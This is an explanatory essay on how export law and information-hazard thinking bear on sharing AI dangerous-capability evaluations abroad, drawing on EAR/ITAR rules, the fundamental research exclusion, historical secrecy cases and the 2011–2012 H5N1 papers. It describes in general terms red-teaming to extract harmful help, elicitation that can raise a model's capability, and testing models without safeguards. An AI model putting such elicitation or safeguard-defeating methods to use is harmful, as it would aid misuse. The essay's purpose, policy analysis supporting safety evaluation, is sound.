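# Export controls and information hazards in sharing dangerous capability evaluations across borders

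## What an evaluation produces and why sending it abroad raises legal and safety questions

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can help cause serious harm, for example with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or with cyberattacks. AI companies run these evaluations on their own models. Outside firms and government bodies, such as the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also run them. These testers are in different countries and often examine the same few models, so they have good reason to share questions, methods and results. Export controls can hinder this sharing because they restrict the movement of some technical knowledge as well as goods. Testers may also hold back out of caution, because a good test of whether a model can help build a weapon includes a description of what good help would look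 like.

### How an evaluation runs

An evaluation starts with a threat model, a written account of who might do harm, by what route, and at which step an AI model could make a difference. Evaluators judge that difference against what the same person could already do with a search engine and a library. They cannot test for everything, so they also use the threat model to set priorities. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that testers should begin with capabilities that could lead to a pandemic, since a transmissible disease spreads by itself while the damage from a toxin stays limited. They also want tests based on capabilities instead of lists of named pathogens, because lists go out of date and give false reassurance. They accept that lists still work for controlling access to whole organisms, including through export law.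 Evaluators who take this advice will describe their work in terms that do not match the lists export officials use.

The testers then write the evaluation dataset, the questions, tasks and answer keys, whose form depends on the kind of test. Pannu and colleagues name three main kinds: automated tasks, such as multiple-choice questions; red-teaming, in which people or other AI models try to get harmful help from the model; and human uplift studies, randomised trials in which only some participants have the model.

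The next step is elicitation, in which testers try to get the model's best performance. A low score is reassuring only if competent testers tried hard to get a high one, because a model asked a question once, in plain words, often does worse than it could. Testers therefore rephrase the prompt, give the model tools such as web search or a place to run code, let it try many times, and sometimes train it further on similar problems. They may also test a version without the usual safeguards (the training, filters and access rules that stop a model from giving harmful help).

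Evaluators score multiple-choice tests by matching answers to a key. Specialists or a second AI model grade longer answers against a rubric that lists what a correct answer would contain. Cyber tasks can often be scored automatically, because the model either gets into the practice machine or fails to. Subject experts then check whether the questions were sound and whether a high score would mean the model could help someone in practice, which requires judgement and is sometimes disputed. The evaluators report the results, usually in a full version for the company or government that ordered the test and a less detailed one for the public.

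Early reports were easy to publish because they contained little that needed to be kept secret. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, describe two small uplift studies from late 2023 and early 2024. People playing attackers did not plan better, by a statistically significant margin, with a leading model than with ordinary search engines. In one of the studies, experts with access to GPT-4 scored higher on all five measures, but chance could explain the differences. Those models have since been superseded, and a report that a model gives substantial help, with the evidence attached, is much harder to share.

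### The files that a test leaves behind

A dangerous capability evaluation produces at least five kinds of material, which differ a good deal in what an outsider could do with them.

The first products of an evaluation are its dataset of questions and the answer key. The key is more sensitive because it gives expert-checked answers to questions chosen for their bearing on serious harm, but the questions alone still show which steps the experts think are hard. Keeping both private also protects the test's validity. If they leak onto the internet, developers may accidentally train future models on them, and a model that has memorised the answers will pass without having the ability being tested.

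The elicitation method may be only a page long, but it can be more useful than the dataset to a capable recipient. Another tester needs the method to reproduce the result, but a person with bad intentions could use the same prompts and tools to elicit more capability from the same model.

Raw transcripts record everything the model wrote, including any harmful help it gave, and they mix good advice with confident errors. A reader who also has the grades can tell which parts to believe, so the transcripts and grades together are more dangerous than either file alone.

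Scores are the least detailed output of an evaluation. They let governments and companies compare models and follow trends, and they also show which model is best at what.

Red-team findings come from experts who deliberately try to get harmful help from a model or to defeat its safeguards. A finding may describe a weakness in a product that millions of people can use today. It becomes less dangerous once the company fixes the weakness, although a similar trick may still work on another company's model. The people who most need to see the finding quickly are those who can fix the weakness or check for it in other models, and some of them will be abroad.

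### Information hazards

The vocabulary for the safety side of the problem comes from philosophy. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Of the many types he lists, three matter most for evaluations, and a school exam can illustrate them.

Suppose a teacher has set an exam for Friday. A copy of the paper with its answers is a data hazard, because it contains specific data that does damage if it gets out. The remark that this teacher always reuses old papers is an idea hazard. It contains no answers, but a pupil who hears it can work out how to find them. Now suppose the old papers have sat unread on the third shelf of the school library for years, and the teacher emails the class to say that this shelf is out of bounds. The email is an attention hazard,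 because it raises the risk without disclosing anything secret.

Bostrom argues that attention matters because an adversary has to search through countless ways to do harm, and anything that shortens the search helps. So the better defenders become at finding their own worst weaknesses, which is roughly an evaluation team's job, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker. The risk also begins before anyone shares anything. Bostrom notes that military research produces blueprints that spies can steal, so it may arm the enemy it was meant to deter. A carefully built dataset on a company server could likewise be stolen and help the attackers it was meant to guard against.

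The three types of hazard fit the evaluation files fairly well. An answer key is chiefly a data hazard, and a score is mostly an attention hazard. An elicitation method can be a data hazard when it is a full recipe and an idea hazard when it is one sentence at a conference. These distinctions help in assessing a common argument for release, that everything in the file is already on the internet. If that is true, most of the data hazard is gone, but the attention hazard remains because the file still saves readers the work of selecting and checking the facts.

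Bostrom also warns, though, that clumsy attempts to suppress a subject often backfire, since an adversary may infer that the hidden thing is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. His typology expressly leaves aside how common or serious these harms are and how they compare with the benefits of openness. One can find an attention hazard in almost any discussion of safety, so finding one doesn't settle whether to share a file.

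### Why one person can override many

People who accept all of this will still disagree about a particular file, and any one of them who holds a copy can release it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show what happens when each acts on an honest private judgement. Let *V* be the true value of releasing the file, negative if release does more harm than good. Each of *N* people estimates *V* with some random error and releases the file if the estimate comes out above zero. If *p* is the chance that one person wrongly gets a positive estimate, then the chance that at least one of them does is

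1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose releasing a file would be harmful, with *V* = −1, and people's errors in estimating that value follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person working alone would release the file about 16% of the time. With four people the chance of release is about 50%, and with ten it is about 82%. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased, but the most optimistic estimate determines whether the file is released, and that estimate tends to be further above the truth in a larger group. Bostrom and colleagues give the rabbits of Australia as a real example. Many landowners could have introduced them. In 1859 one of them, Thomas Austin, thought a few would do little harm and imported a dozen or two, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

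One remedy is for each person to set a higher threshold of estimated value before acting. In a worked example where true values vary around zero as widely as the errors in estimating them, the best threshold is zero for one person, 0.54 for two and 1 for four. Another remedy is to discuss the decision first, though this may be impossible when explaining the reasoning would reveal the hazard. A third is to defer to an institution. *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the argument, cites laws and a group of scientific journals that agreed to screen papers open to misuse. Export licensing can serve the same purpose because it takes the decision away from the most confident researcher.

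When any one of several parties can block a step, the same arithmetic leads to too little action, because the most pessimistic estimate decides. A company's lawyers, a ministry and a foreign partner may each hold such a veto over an evaluation. An online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, raises the more basic objection that unilateral action has on the whole served people well, and reports that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour their principle. The model also assumes independent errors, but evaluators read the same papers and talk to one another, so their mistakes probably overlap and the true risk is lower than the formula gives. Even so, each new country on the distribution list adds people who hold the file, which seems likely to mean more leaks.

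### What counts as an export

Sharing an evaluation abroad also raises questions under export law. The United States has two main sets of export rules. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), best known for covering "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The State Department runs the stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover the military items on the US Munitions List and related technical data.

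Both cover more than physical shipments. The EAR also cover controlled technology, meaning non-public information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Emailing this information to someone abroad is an export. So is an oral briefing to a foreign national inside the United States, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 730*. Under the Bureau's *Part 734*, letting a foreign colleague look at something that reveals the technology is also a release. According to a legal primer on JD Supra, an export can happen in an office break room or through a shared screen on a video call.

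Lawyers call a release to a foreign national inside the United States a deemed export, because the law treats the information as having gone to that person's country. The rule does not cover US citizens, permanent residents or certain protected individuals, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *What is a deemed export?* explains. The two regimes determine nationality differently. The EAR uses the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The ITAR, in the text that CustomsMobile reproduces, treats the release as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or currently holds permanent residency. An engineer who is a former Chinese citizen and now holds only British citizenship would count as British under the EAR, but as both British and Chinese under the ITAR.

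Export rules can still apply after the information arrives. If a British laboratory receives controlled US technology and shows it to an employee from a third country, that is a deemed reexport and may need its own permission. Under Part 734, sending or storing unclassified technology abroad does not count as an export if end-to-end encryption of an approved standard protects it and nobody intentionally stores it in a listed country, such as China. But anyone who shares the decryption key knowing that it will let a person without the necessary permission open the files needs the same authorisation as for sharing the files themselves.

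Not every export that falls under these rules needs a licence, which is a government's permission for a particular transfer. Under the EAR, an exporter usually starts with the Commerce Control List, which describes items by their technical features. The exporter finds the item's entry, then checks a chart to see whether that kind of item needs a licence for the destination country. A licence may also be necessary because of who the recipient is or what they plan to do, and almost everything bound for an embargoed country such as Cuba needs one. BIS notes that only a relatively small share of the exports under its rules require a licence application. Published information and the results of fundamental research fall outside the EAR, though people have argued for decades about the limits of this exemption.

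Other countries have their own control lists, and many of them match for chemical and biological items because of the Australia Group, which began in 1985 after chemical weapons were used in the Iran–Iraq war. According to the Australia Group's *Introduction*, its participants take on no legally binding obligations, but they agree on common control lists and each applies them through national law. The lists cover 89 chemicals used to make chemical weapons, along with pathogens, dual-use equipment and related technology, according to the group's *Activities*. The group has 42 member countries, including the United States, Britain and Canada but not China, plus the European Union. At its meeting in Paris in June 2026, the Australia Group (2026) discussed AI and "intangible technology transfer", which means know-how shared by email or conversation. The chair's statement mentioned AI's benefits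 and risks but announced no control on evaluations. Each government still decides for itself what to license, so two allies with identical lists can reach different decisions about the same file.

### One package, three recipients

A hypothetical US company has tested its newest model for biological and cyber risks and wants others to check the work. Its evaluation package contains the questions and answer key, notes on elicitation, the raw transcripts, a table of scores and a memo on which safeguards failed. The company has three recipients in mind. UK AISI would download the files in London and rerun the tests. A Canadian employee, who lives in San Francisco on a work visa and has no US permanent residence, would read them on an office screen. A research group at a Chinese university would get them by email. The group studies the same risks and could try the questions on Chinese models.

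The company might send all three the same package, or give one of them everything and another only the scores. Either way, it has to decide for each file and recipient whether sharing is lawful and, separately, whether it is wise. Sharing a file that no regulation covers may still give a stranger a working method, and a licence rule may delay a warning to people who could act on it.

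## How US law came to exempt fundamental research, and how the exemption has been read since

The fundamental research exclusion is the largest gap in US controls on technical knowledge. It leaves research meant for open publication outside export law. Officials wrote it in the 1980s with university science in mind, after several years of argument over whether the government could stop private citizens and academics from publishing what they had worked out for themselves. Its wording still determines which unpublished findings a researcher can freely send to a colleague abroad, and an AI company that tests its own models must apply the same rules to its files.

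### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, had an article ready by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, on how a hydrogen bomb works. The managing editor sent the draft to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Officials answered that a significant part of the text was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The editors decided to publish anyway, and the government sued.

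Congress created the category of Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Under the 1954 Act that replaced it, the category includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, except data the government has deliberately removed. Other government information becomes secret only after an official decides that it needs protection. Restricted Data is secret without any such decision, which is why lawyers call it "born secret", and it can come from someone with no security clearance who has read only library books.

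Morland maintained that all his information came from unclassified sources. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) found concepts in the draft that he could not find in the public literature, and he granted a preliminary injunction, which barred publication while the case continued. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb takes heavy industry and many skilled scientists, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid blind alleys. He also gave weight to Morland's skill in separating relevant facts from irrelevant ones, much as Bostrom would later argue that selection alone can help an attacker. The government went further and argued that facts from public sources could become secret once somebody put them together. Warren did not need to rely on that theory, because he had already found unpublished concepts in the text.

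Warren's main argument compared two possible mistakes. Wrongly silencing a magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but people can repair that damage later. Wrongly letting it publish might open the way to nuclear annihilation. The comparison leaves out how likely each mistake is to cause the harm, and a judge who reasons this way will nearly always side with the censor when the subject is frightening enough. Warren admitted that wise and patriotic people disagreed about the case. He also took up the Federation of American Scientists' suggestion of an out-of-court settlement and offered a panel of mediators, but the two sides did not agree to it. The Federation had warned that recombinant DNA might one day raise the same conflict.

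The injunction lasted about six months. *United States v. Progressive Inc*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University, describes how it ended. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator and listed published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. A private citizen, Charles Hansen, then disclosed the secret in a letter to another senator, which a newspaper also printed. The government gave up, an appeals court vacated the injunction, and Morland's article came out in November 1979. Warren's opinion is weak authority because it supported a preliminary order that a higher court vacated, although the entry treats it as a continuing precedent. No court finally decided whether Congress can make a private person's ideas secret from the moment they arise.

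### The voluntary review of cryptography papers

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, was having a similar argument with mathematicians. Banisar's *Stopping Science* traces the government's efforts to limit public cryptography to the end of the Second World War and attributes them to its wish to monitor communications anywhere in the world. In the mid-1970s, university researchers began to publish ciphers strong enough to hinder that monitoring. The ITAR treated cryptographic equipment and its technical data as munitions, and in 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineering society that presenting papers at an international conference could break the law. The next year, the government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, then lifted it within months after a public controversy.

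By the end of 1980 Congress saw these disputes as related. The House Committee on Government Operations examined invention secrecy, public cryptography and atomic Restricted Data in a single investigation, *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, at first wanted a legal power to review papers before publication. Instead, according to *Regulating Contested Reality* in Technology's Stories, a study group of more than twenty people from government, industry and universities agreed on a voluntary system, with one member, Davida, dissenting. Authors could send their manuscripts to the NSA, which could ask for changes but not require them. By 1982 researchers had submitted 25 papers without mishap.

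Critics doubted that the review was really voluntary. The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research* reported in 1981 on a committee that wanted funding for basic research kept clearly separate from the handling of its security implications, and that feared similar intrusions in other fields if mathematicians gave way. The doubt is reasonable, because researchers who depend on an agency's grants are not quite free to refuse a review it encourages. The figure of 25 papers is weak evidence that authors found the system tolerable, since those who expected an objection could have chosen not to take part.

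### The Corson report and its gray area

In January 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency, told a meeting of American scientists that a workable balance between science and security would be hard to find. Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, wrote in *Physics Today* that the speech set off a wide discussion. He had recently finished chairing a study of the question for the National Academies. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored the study, which appeared as *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), better known as the Corson report.

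The National Academies panel accepted that the Soviet Union was acquiring Western technology on a scale that hurt US security. But nobody could show the panel a documented case in which open scientific communication had directly caused a critical loss, and its members were confident that equipment sales, spying and illegal trade had done more harm. They conceded that a lack of documented cases did not prove a lack of Soviet intent, and that a good deal of basic science had certainly flowed east. They also recognized that closed research loses the outside critics who catch its errors, and that the best scientists may avoid a field where they cannot publish.

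The panel worried less about scientific results than about know-how, the practical steps or "recipe" that turn a principle into a working product. It thought people rarely passed on know-how through papers or short conversations and usually learned it by working alongside someone for months, so it worried mainly about long visits to high-technology laboratories. This reassurance about papers depends on recipes being hard to write down, so it would not extend to a document that explained one well enough for a stranger to follow.

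The panel recommended no restrictions of any kind on university research unless the technology met all four of these conditions:

- It is developing rapidly, with a short time from basic science to application.
- It has identifiable direct military uses, or has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
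- The United States is the only source, or the other possible sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Some of the research that met these conditions would deserve classification. The panel called the rest a gray area and expected very little research to fall into it. It would allow two restrictions on government-funded work in the gray area, both by written agreement. A contract could bar nationals of designated countries from taking part directly in the project. It could also require the authors to send a manuscript to the funding agency at the same time as to the publisher. The agency would then have 60 days to ask for changes, but it could not order them, and the university would keep the right to publish. The panel wanted officials to keep a count of such restrictions and advised them not to use the EAR or the ITAR in the gray area. It doubted that the voluntary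 system for cryptography would suit most other fields.

### The directive of 1985

President Ronald Reagan took the panel's general advice but left out its middle category. His National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. It distinguishes this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production, whose results are ordinarily restricted for commercial or security reasons.

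Under the policy, the products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control over the results of federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories, the government is to use classification. Each agency must decide whether classification is appropriate before it awards a grant or contract, and must review its awards from time to time. An agency that wants secrecy therefore has to say so early and through a formal procedure, and a university that refuses classified work, as most did, can turn the money down. Because classification is the only control the policy provides, the government has no agreed way to handle a finding that seems too dangerous to publish but does not meet the standard for classification. In 2006 the Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National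 Security Concerns* was still setting out options for such findings, from self-regulation by scientists and screening by publishers to compulsory review by funding agencies.

NSDD-189 bars agencies from restricting unclassified fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". Soon afterwards, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that a careful reading of the directive and its cover memorandum revealed a loophole. That loophole may be, at least in part, the exception for statutes, since export controls also rest on statutes. The current statute for dual-use items is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress deliberately drafted in broad terms, as *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) explains. A presidential directive about classification therefore could never by itself have exempted research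 from export law. Researchers get that exemption from the export regulations, which borrowed the directive's definition.

Later governments kept the policy. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) records that Condoleezza Rice reaffirmed it as national security adviser after the attacks of September 2001, and that Ashton Carter did so for the Defense Department in 2010. Under an executive order of 2009, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produced, commissioned or controls. Two laws make exceptions for private information. The Atomic Energy Act still covers data about nuclear weapons, whoever produced it, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government keep a patent application secret if disclosure might damage national security, as it did for a time with Davida's. To control most other privately produced findings,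 officials have to use export law or ask for voluntary cooperation.

### What the Commerce Department's rules exempt

The EAR have exclusions for published information and fundamental research. The Commerce Department gave both their present form in June 2016, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* revised many terms. As of August 2026, the fundamental research section had not changed since 2016, and the publication section had last been amended in April 2024. In November 2026, the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) amended other provisions in the same part of the regulations, but the changes it describes concern chips and data centres.

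Under section 734.7, unclassified technology or software counts as published once it is available to the public without restrictions on its further spread. Making it available through a public library, an open conference, a subscription that anyone can buy or a public website is enough. The section does not require the author to get permission first. The two exceptions are some encryption software and files that are ready to load into a machine that makes guns, which stay under the EAR even after publication. Commerce can therefore control published material, though it has rarely done so.

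Material can also count as published before the public sees it. eCFR's *Published*, the government's online text of the section, includes a manuscript, an algorithm or a "computer-readable dataset" that an author submits with the intention of making it public if it is accepted. The author may send it to domestic or foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers, to researchers doing fundamental research, or to the organisers of an open conference. So a US scientist who emails a dataset to a foreign journal for peer review has not exported controlled technology, even if the journal later rejects it. This provision does not apply if the scientist sends the same dataset to the same reviewer on the understanding that nobody will release it.

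Section 734.8 deals with fundamental research. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines this as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and on which the researchers have accepted no restrictions to protect commercial secrets or national security. Technology that arises during or results from such research is outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish it. The test is whether the researchers are free to publish, so a company laboratory can qualify as well as a university. The Bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirm that research intended for publication qualifies even if no scientific journal accepts it.

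A sponsor may review a paper before publication without the research losing the exclusion, but only for narrow reasons. It may check that publication won't compromise patent rights, provided this causes no more than a temporary delay. It may also check that the authors haven't inadvertently revealed proprietary information it gave them. Scientists at federal agencies and federally funded research centres may go through their employer's own release system. None of these provisions lets a sponsor veto findings because it dislikes them or considers them dangerous.

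Researchers who voluntarily submit a paper for US government review still count as intending to publish if they follow the review and any resulting controls when they release it. If the government funded the research and attached specific security controls, such as a right to refuse publication or a ban on foreign participants, the results qualify for the exclusion once the researchers have met those controls and are free to publish. A general reminder about export laws in a contract does not count as a specific control. Research that loses the exclusion because its authors accepted restrictions can regain it when the restrictions expire or the parties remove them.

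The exclusion covers the results of research but not all of its inputs, so a project with open results may still have to restrict access to some of the material it uses. If a manufacturer lends a university the unpublished design data for a controlled sensor, that data stays controlled, and showing it to a foreign doctoral student may need a licence even if the student's thesis will be openly available. SLAC's *Fundamental Research*, guidance from a national laboratory in California, applies the same limit to inputs under both the EAR and the ITAR. Without this limit, any company could escape the rules by passing its blueprints through a cooperative laboratory that used them in an experiment.

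### The narrower rule for military data

The ITAR contain a similar exemption in their definition of "public domain". The text reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Public domain* as of February 2026 defines the term as published information that is generally accessible to the public, and lists the ways information can become accessible. One is through fundamental research, but only at accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States, so private companies' laboratories and foreign universities do not qualify. University research also does not qualify if the university or its researchers accept restrictions on publishing the results, or if the government funds the work and attaches specific controls on access and dissemination.

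Ordinary publication is also harder under the ITAR. An open conference counts as publication only if it takes place in the United States. The provision for public release "in any form", the most natural fit for a website, applies only after the responsible government agency approves the release. Someone who posts controlled military data online without that approval has probably broken the rules, whereas under the EAR the same act would usually free the data from control.

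The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms* (2015) proposed new definitions of public domain and of the product of fundamental research. When Commerce adopted its own revised definitions in 2016, State changed comparable terms such as "export" and "release", but its public domain rule still contains the university limit. The two regimes therefore still apply "fundamental research" to different sets of people.

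A retired professor's conviction shows how the ITAR can apply on a campus. John Reece Roth, an electrical engineer at the University of Tennessee, worked with a small company on a US Air Force contract to use plasma, a gas that conducts electricity, to control drones in flight. He gave two graduate students, one from China and one from Iran, access to the project's technical data, and in 2006 he travelled to China with project files on his computer. The university's export control officer had warned him that the work was controlled. In 2008 a jury convicted him of conspiracy, wire fraud and fifteen counts of exporting defence articles and services without a licence, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

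In *United States v. Roth* (2011), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit upheld the convictions. It agreed that the project's data fell under the Munitions List, and held that the prosecution had to prove that Roth knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the particular item was on the list. The outcome did not depend on the outer limits of fundamental research, so the case offers little guidance on a borderline project with no military contract. It does show that working at a university and having a student as an ordinary member of the research team are no defence when the work itself is controlled.

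### Source code as speech

Authors in the United States may also be protected by the First Amendment, which bars the government from restricting free speech. Two cases from the 1990s tested it against export controls on encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a cipher he had devised, along with its source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The State Department told him he needed a licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for him 2–1. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas. It also held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a decision and did not provide for adequate review by a court.

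The judges deliberately kept their ruling narrow and did not hold that all software is speech. The Ninth Circuit later withdrew the opinion and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and the larger panel never decided the question.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the web for a course on computers and the law. Commerce officials told him he could export a printed book chapter containing such code but needed a licence to export the code in electronic form. The EAR still exclude printed books of encryption source code but may cover the electronic versions. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court did not strike down the export rules. It accepted that national security could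 outweigh the interest in free exchange and sent the case back to a lower court to consider the amended regulations.

Instructions in plain English have at least as good a claim to be speech as computer code does, but neither *Bernstein* nor *Junger* established a general right to send technical information abroad. The objection in *Bernstein* was mostly to how officials made decisions, and a licensing system with clear standards, short deadlines and access to a judge might well survive it. In *Junger*, the plaintiff won recognition that code is speech but not the right to export it.

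### Two readings of the exclusion

Researchers and administrators seldom go to court over the exclusion, and in practice university export officers interpret it. Many hold that once a project qualifies as fundamental research, all its results are free of export controls from the start, including a half-finished result that a professor discusses with a foreign student a year before publication. The wording of the EAR supports this reading, since the exclusion covers technology that arises "during" the research. The case is weaker under the ITAR, because its definition of public domain begins with information that has already been published. Even so, AUECO, an association of university export control officers, describes the view that research results fall outside the ITAR as a common interpretation. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* warns, however, that unpublished results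 may not count as public domain until the responsible agency has approved their release.

On the narrow reading, a project loses the exclusion as soon as anyone else has a say over publication. The SUNY Research Foundation's *Export Control Exclusions and Exceptions*, guidance for New York's state universities, warns that a project may lose the exclusion if the university accepts prepublication reviews, a sponsor's approval, limits on foreign staff or controls on access. Under Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's guidance, a project does not qualify if it needs a sponsor's or the government's approval to publish. The New York list is stricter than the EAR on prepublication reviews, because the EAR allows brief ones for patents and for a sponsor's own secrets.

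If a confidentiality agreement only stops researchers from revealing data that a sponsor lent them, it fits the permitted kind of review, and the findings remain free of export controls. If it gives the sponsor control over the findings, it is a restriction, and the exclusion no longer applies to whatever the agreement covers. On sponsors' vetoes, the text of the regulation favors the narrow reading, since section 734.8 ties intent to publish to the freedom to do so. The broad reading is stronger on whether results are free of controls before they are published.

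Universities want the exclusion to be as wide as possible for projects with no restrictions, so that foreign students can work on them, and they refuse contracts that contain restrictions for the same reason. A careful research office will therefore often turn down a confidentiality clause that might have been sensible on safety grounds, because signing it could bring the whole project under export control.

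### How withholding brings information under control

The same logic applies when researchers themselves decide to withhold something. Suppose a US laboratory, working under a grant with no conditions on publication, finds a much better way to make a piece of equipment on the Commerce Control List. As long as the team intends to publish the method, it is not subject to the EAR. If the team posts it on a public website, it becomes published information and remains outside the EAR. But suppose the team decides that the method is too dangerous to publish, so it publishes only the main result and offers the details privately to five trusted laboratories in Britain and Japan. The paper is still outside the EAR, but the details are now subject to it, and each email that contains them is an export.

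This follows from a note to section 734.8, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security recognises that a researcher, institution or company may decide to restrict the release of technology contained in research results. Once they decide to do so, the technology becomes subject to the EAR if it falls within the regulations' general scope, which covers everything in the United States and everything of US origin. The 2017 National Academies committee drew the same conclusion about scientific papers. It said export controls can reach research in two ways, through information that authors redact from a publication and through transfers to foreign scientists.

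The exclusion doesn't cover details of a method that a researcher withholds for fear of accidents or terrorism. The definition of fundamental research mentions only restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons, and the researcher could reasonably argue that this motive is neither. But the note covers a decision to restrict release whatever the motive, and the exclusion separately requires an intent to publish, which the researcher no longer has.

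Most exports subject to the EAR need no licence, and information that does not meet the regulations' definition of technology is outside them whether or not anyone has published it. In the example, the laboratory would have to find the right entry on the control list and check it for Britain and Japan, and it might find that it could send the emails straight away. It could also take the information back outside the regulations by deciding to publish it after all. But it would have to do this legal work, and risk getting it wrong, only because it had chosen not to publish out of caution.

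The rule is sensible because export controls work by keeping information from people who do not have it. Once something is on the open web, requiring a licence to send it to Beijing achieves nothing, but a licence can still protect a method that has been withheld. The law therefore follows what the government can realistically control rather than how dangerous the information is. However, this creates an incentive against limited sharing. Under the EAR, telling everyone usually requires no permission, while telling a few vetted foreigners may require a licence. A scientist who is unsure about a risky finding and has no lawyer to ask may conclude that it is safer to publish everything or to tell nobody.

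Many safety experts recommend that middle course, managed access for vetted people, for dangerous findings. European law has its own exemption for basic scientific research, so a transfer that needs no permission under one system may need it under the other. The US side of this problem arose in 2011, when government advisers asked two research teams to publish their H5N1 bird flu papers without the full methods and to let only scientists with a legitimate need see the rest.

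## The H5N1 papers in the United States, 2011 to 2012: why partial publication failed

In December 2011 the US government backed its advisers' plan to publish the two bird flu papers without their methods, and promised a secure way for scientists and health officials around the world to see what was withheld. Nobody built that system, and by the end of June 2012 both papers had been published with their methods. Export law was one of several reasons the plan failed, and it applied because the researchers had agreed to withhold the details.

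### Two viruses that spread between ferrets

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that began infecting people in China in 1997. *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a Congressional Research Service report (Gottron and Shea, 2012), says that the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 604 human cases and 357 deaths by May 2012, a death rate of 59%. The true rate may be lower, because people with mild infections may never see a doctor. Nearly all the patients caught the virus from poultry. Scientists did not know whether it could ever spread easily from person to person.

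The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid two groups to investigate, one led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The groups worked separately and used different methods, and each produced a virus that passed through the air between ferrets in separate cages. Flu researchers often use ferrets as a stand-in for people, although a virus may behave differently in humans. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, an American journal, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*, a British one.

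The results suggested that H5N1 could evolve in nature to spread among people. Some health experts saw this as a useful warning, because each genetic change in Fouchier's virus had already appeared separately in wild strains, and laboratories could now look for them together. Others saw the results as instructions for starting a pandemic. Kawaoka's virus, a hybrid with a milder flu strain, did not kill the ferrets, and existing vaccines and antiviral drugs worked against it. Fouchier's caused more alarm, partly because he had described it in ominous terms at a conference in Malta in September 2011. He later explained that it spread less well than seasonal flu and killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into their airways.

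### The advice to leave out the methods

The government sent both manuscripts to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts it had created after the anthrax letters of 2001. The board had reviewed a few risky papers, including two in 2005 on the reconstructed 1918 flu virus, and had never advised withholding anything. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* describes how couriers began delivering the manuscripts to eight members on 12 October 2011, with orders to destroy them after review. The rest of the 22 voting members soon joined, and over five and a half weeks they exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls.

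On 21 November, the board decided unanimously to advise the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. People with a legitimate need would get those details privately. The government announced the decision on 20 December. One board member, the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall, had at first disliked redaction and thought it a slippery slope, but he changed his mind when he saw how easily others could repeat the work.

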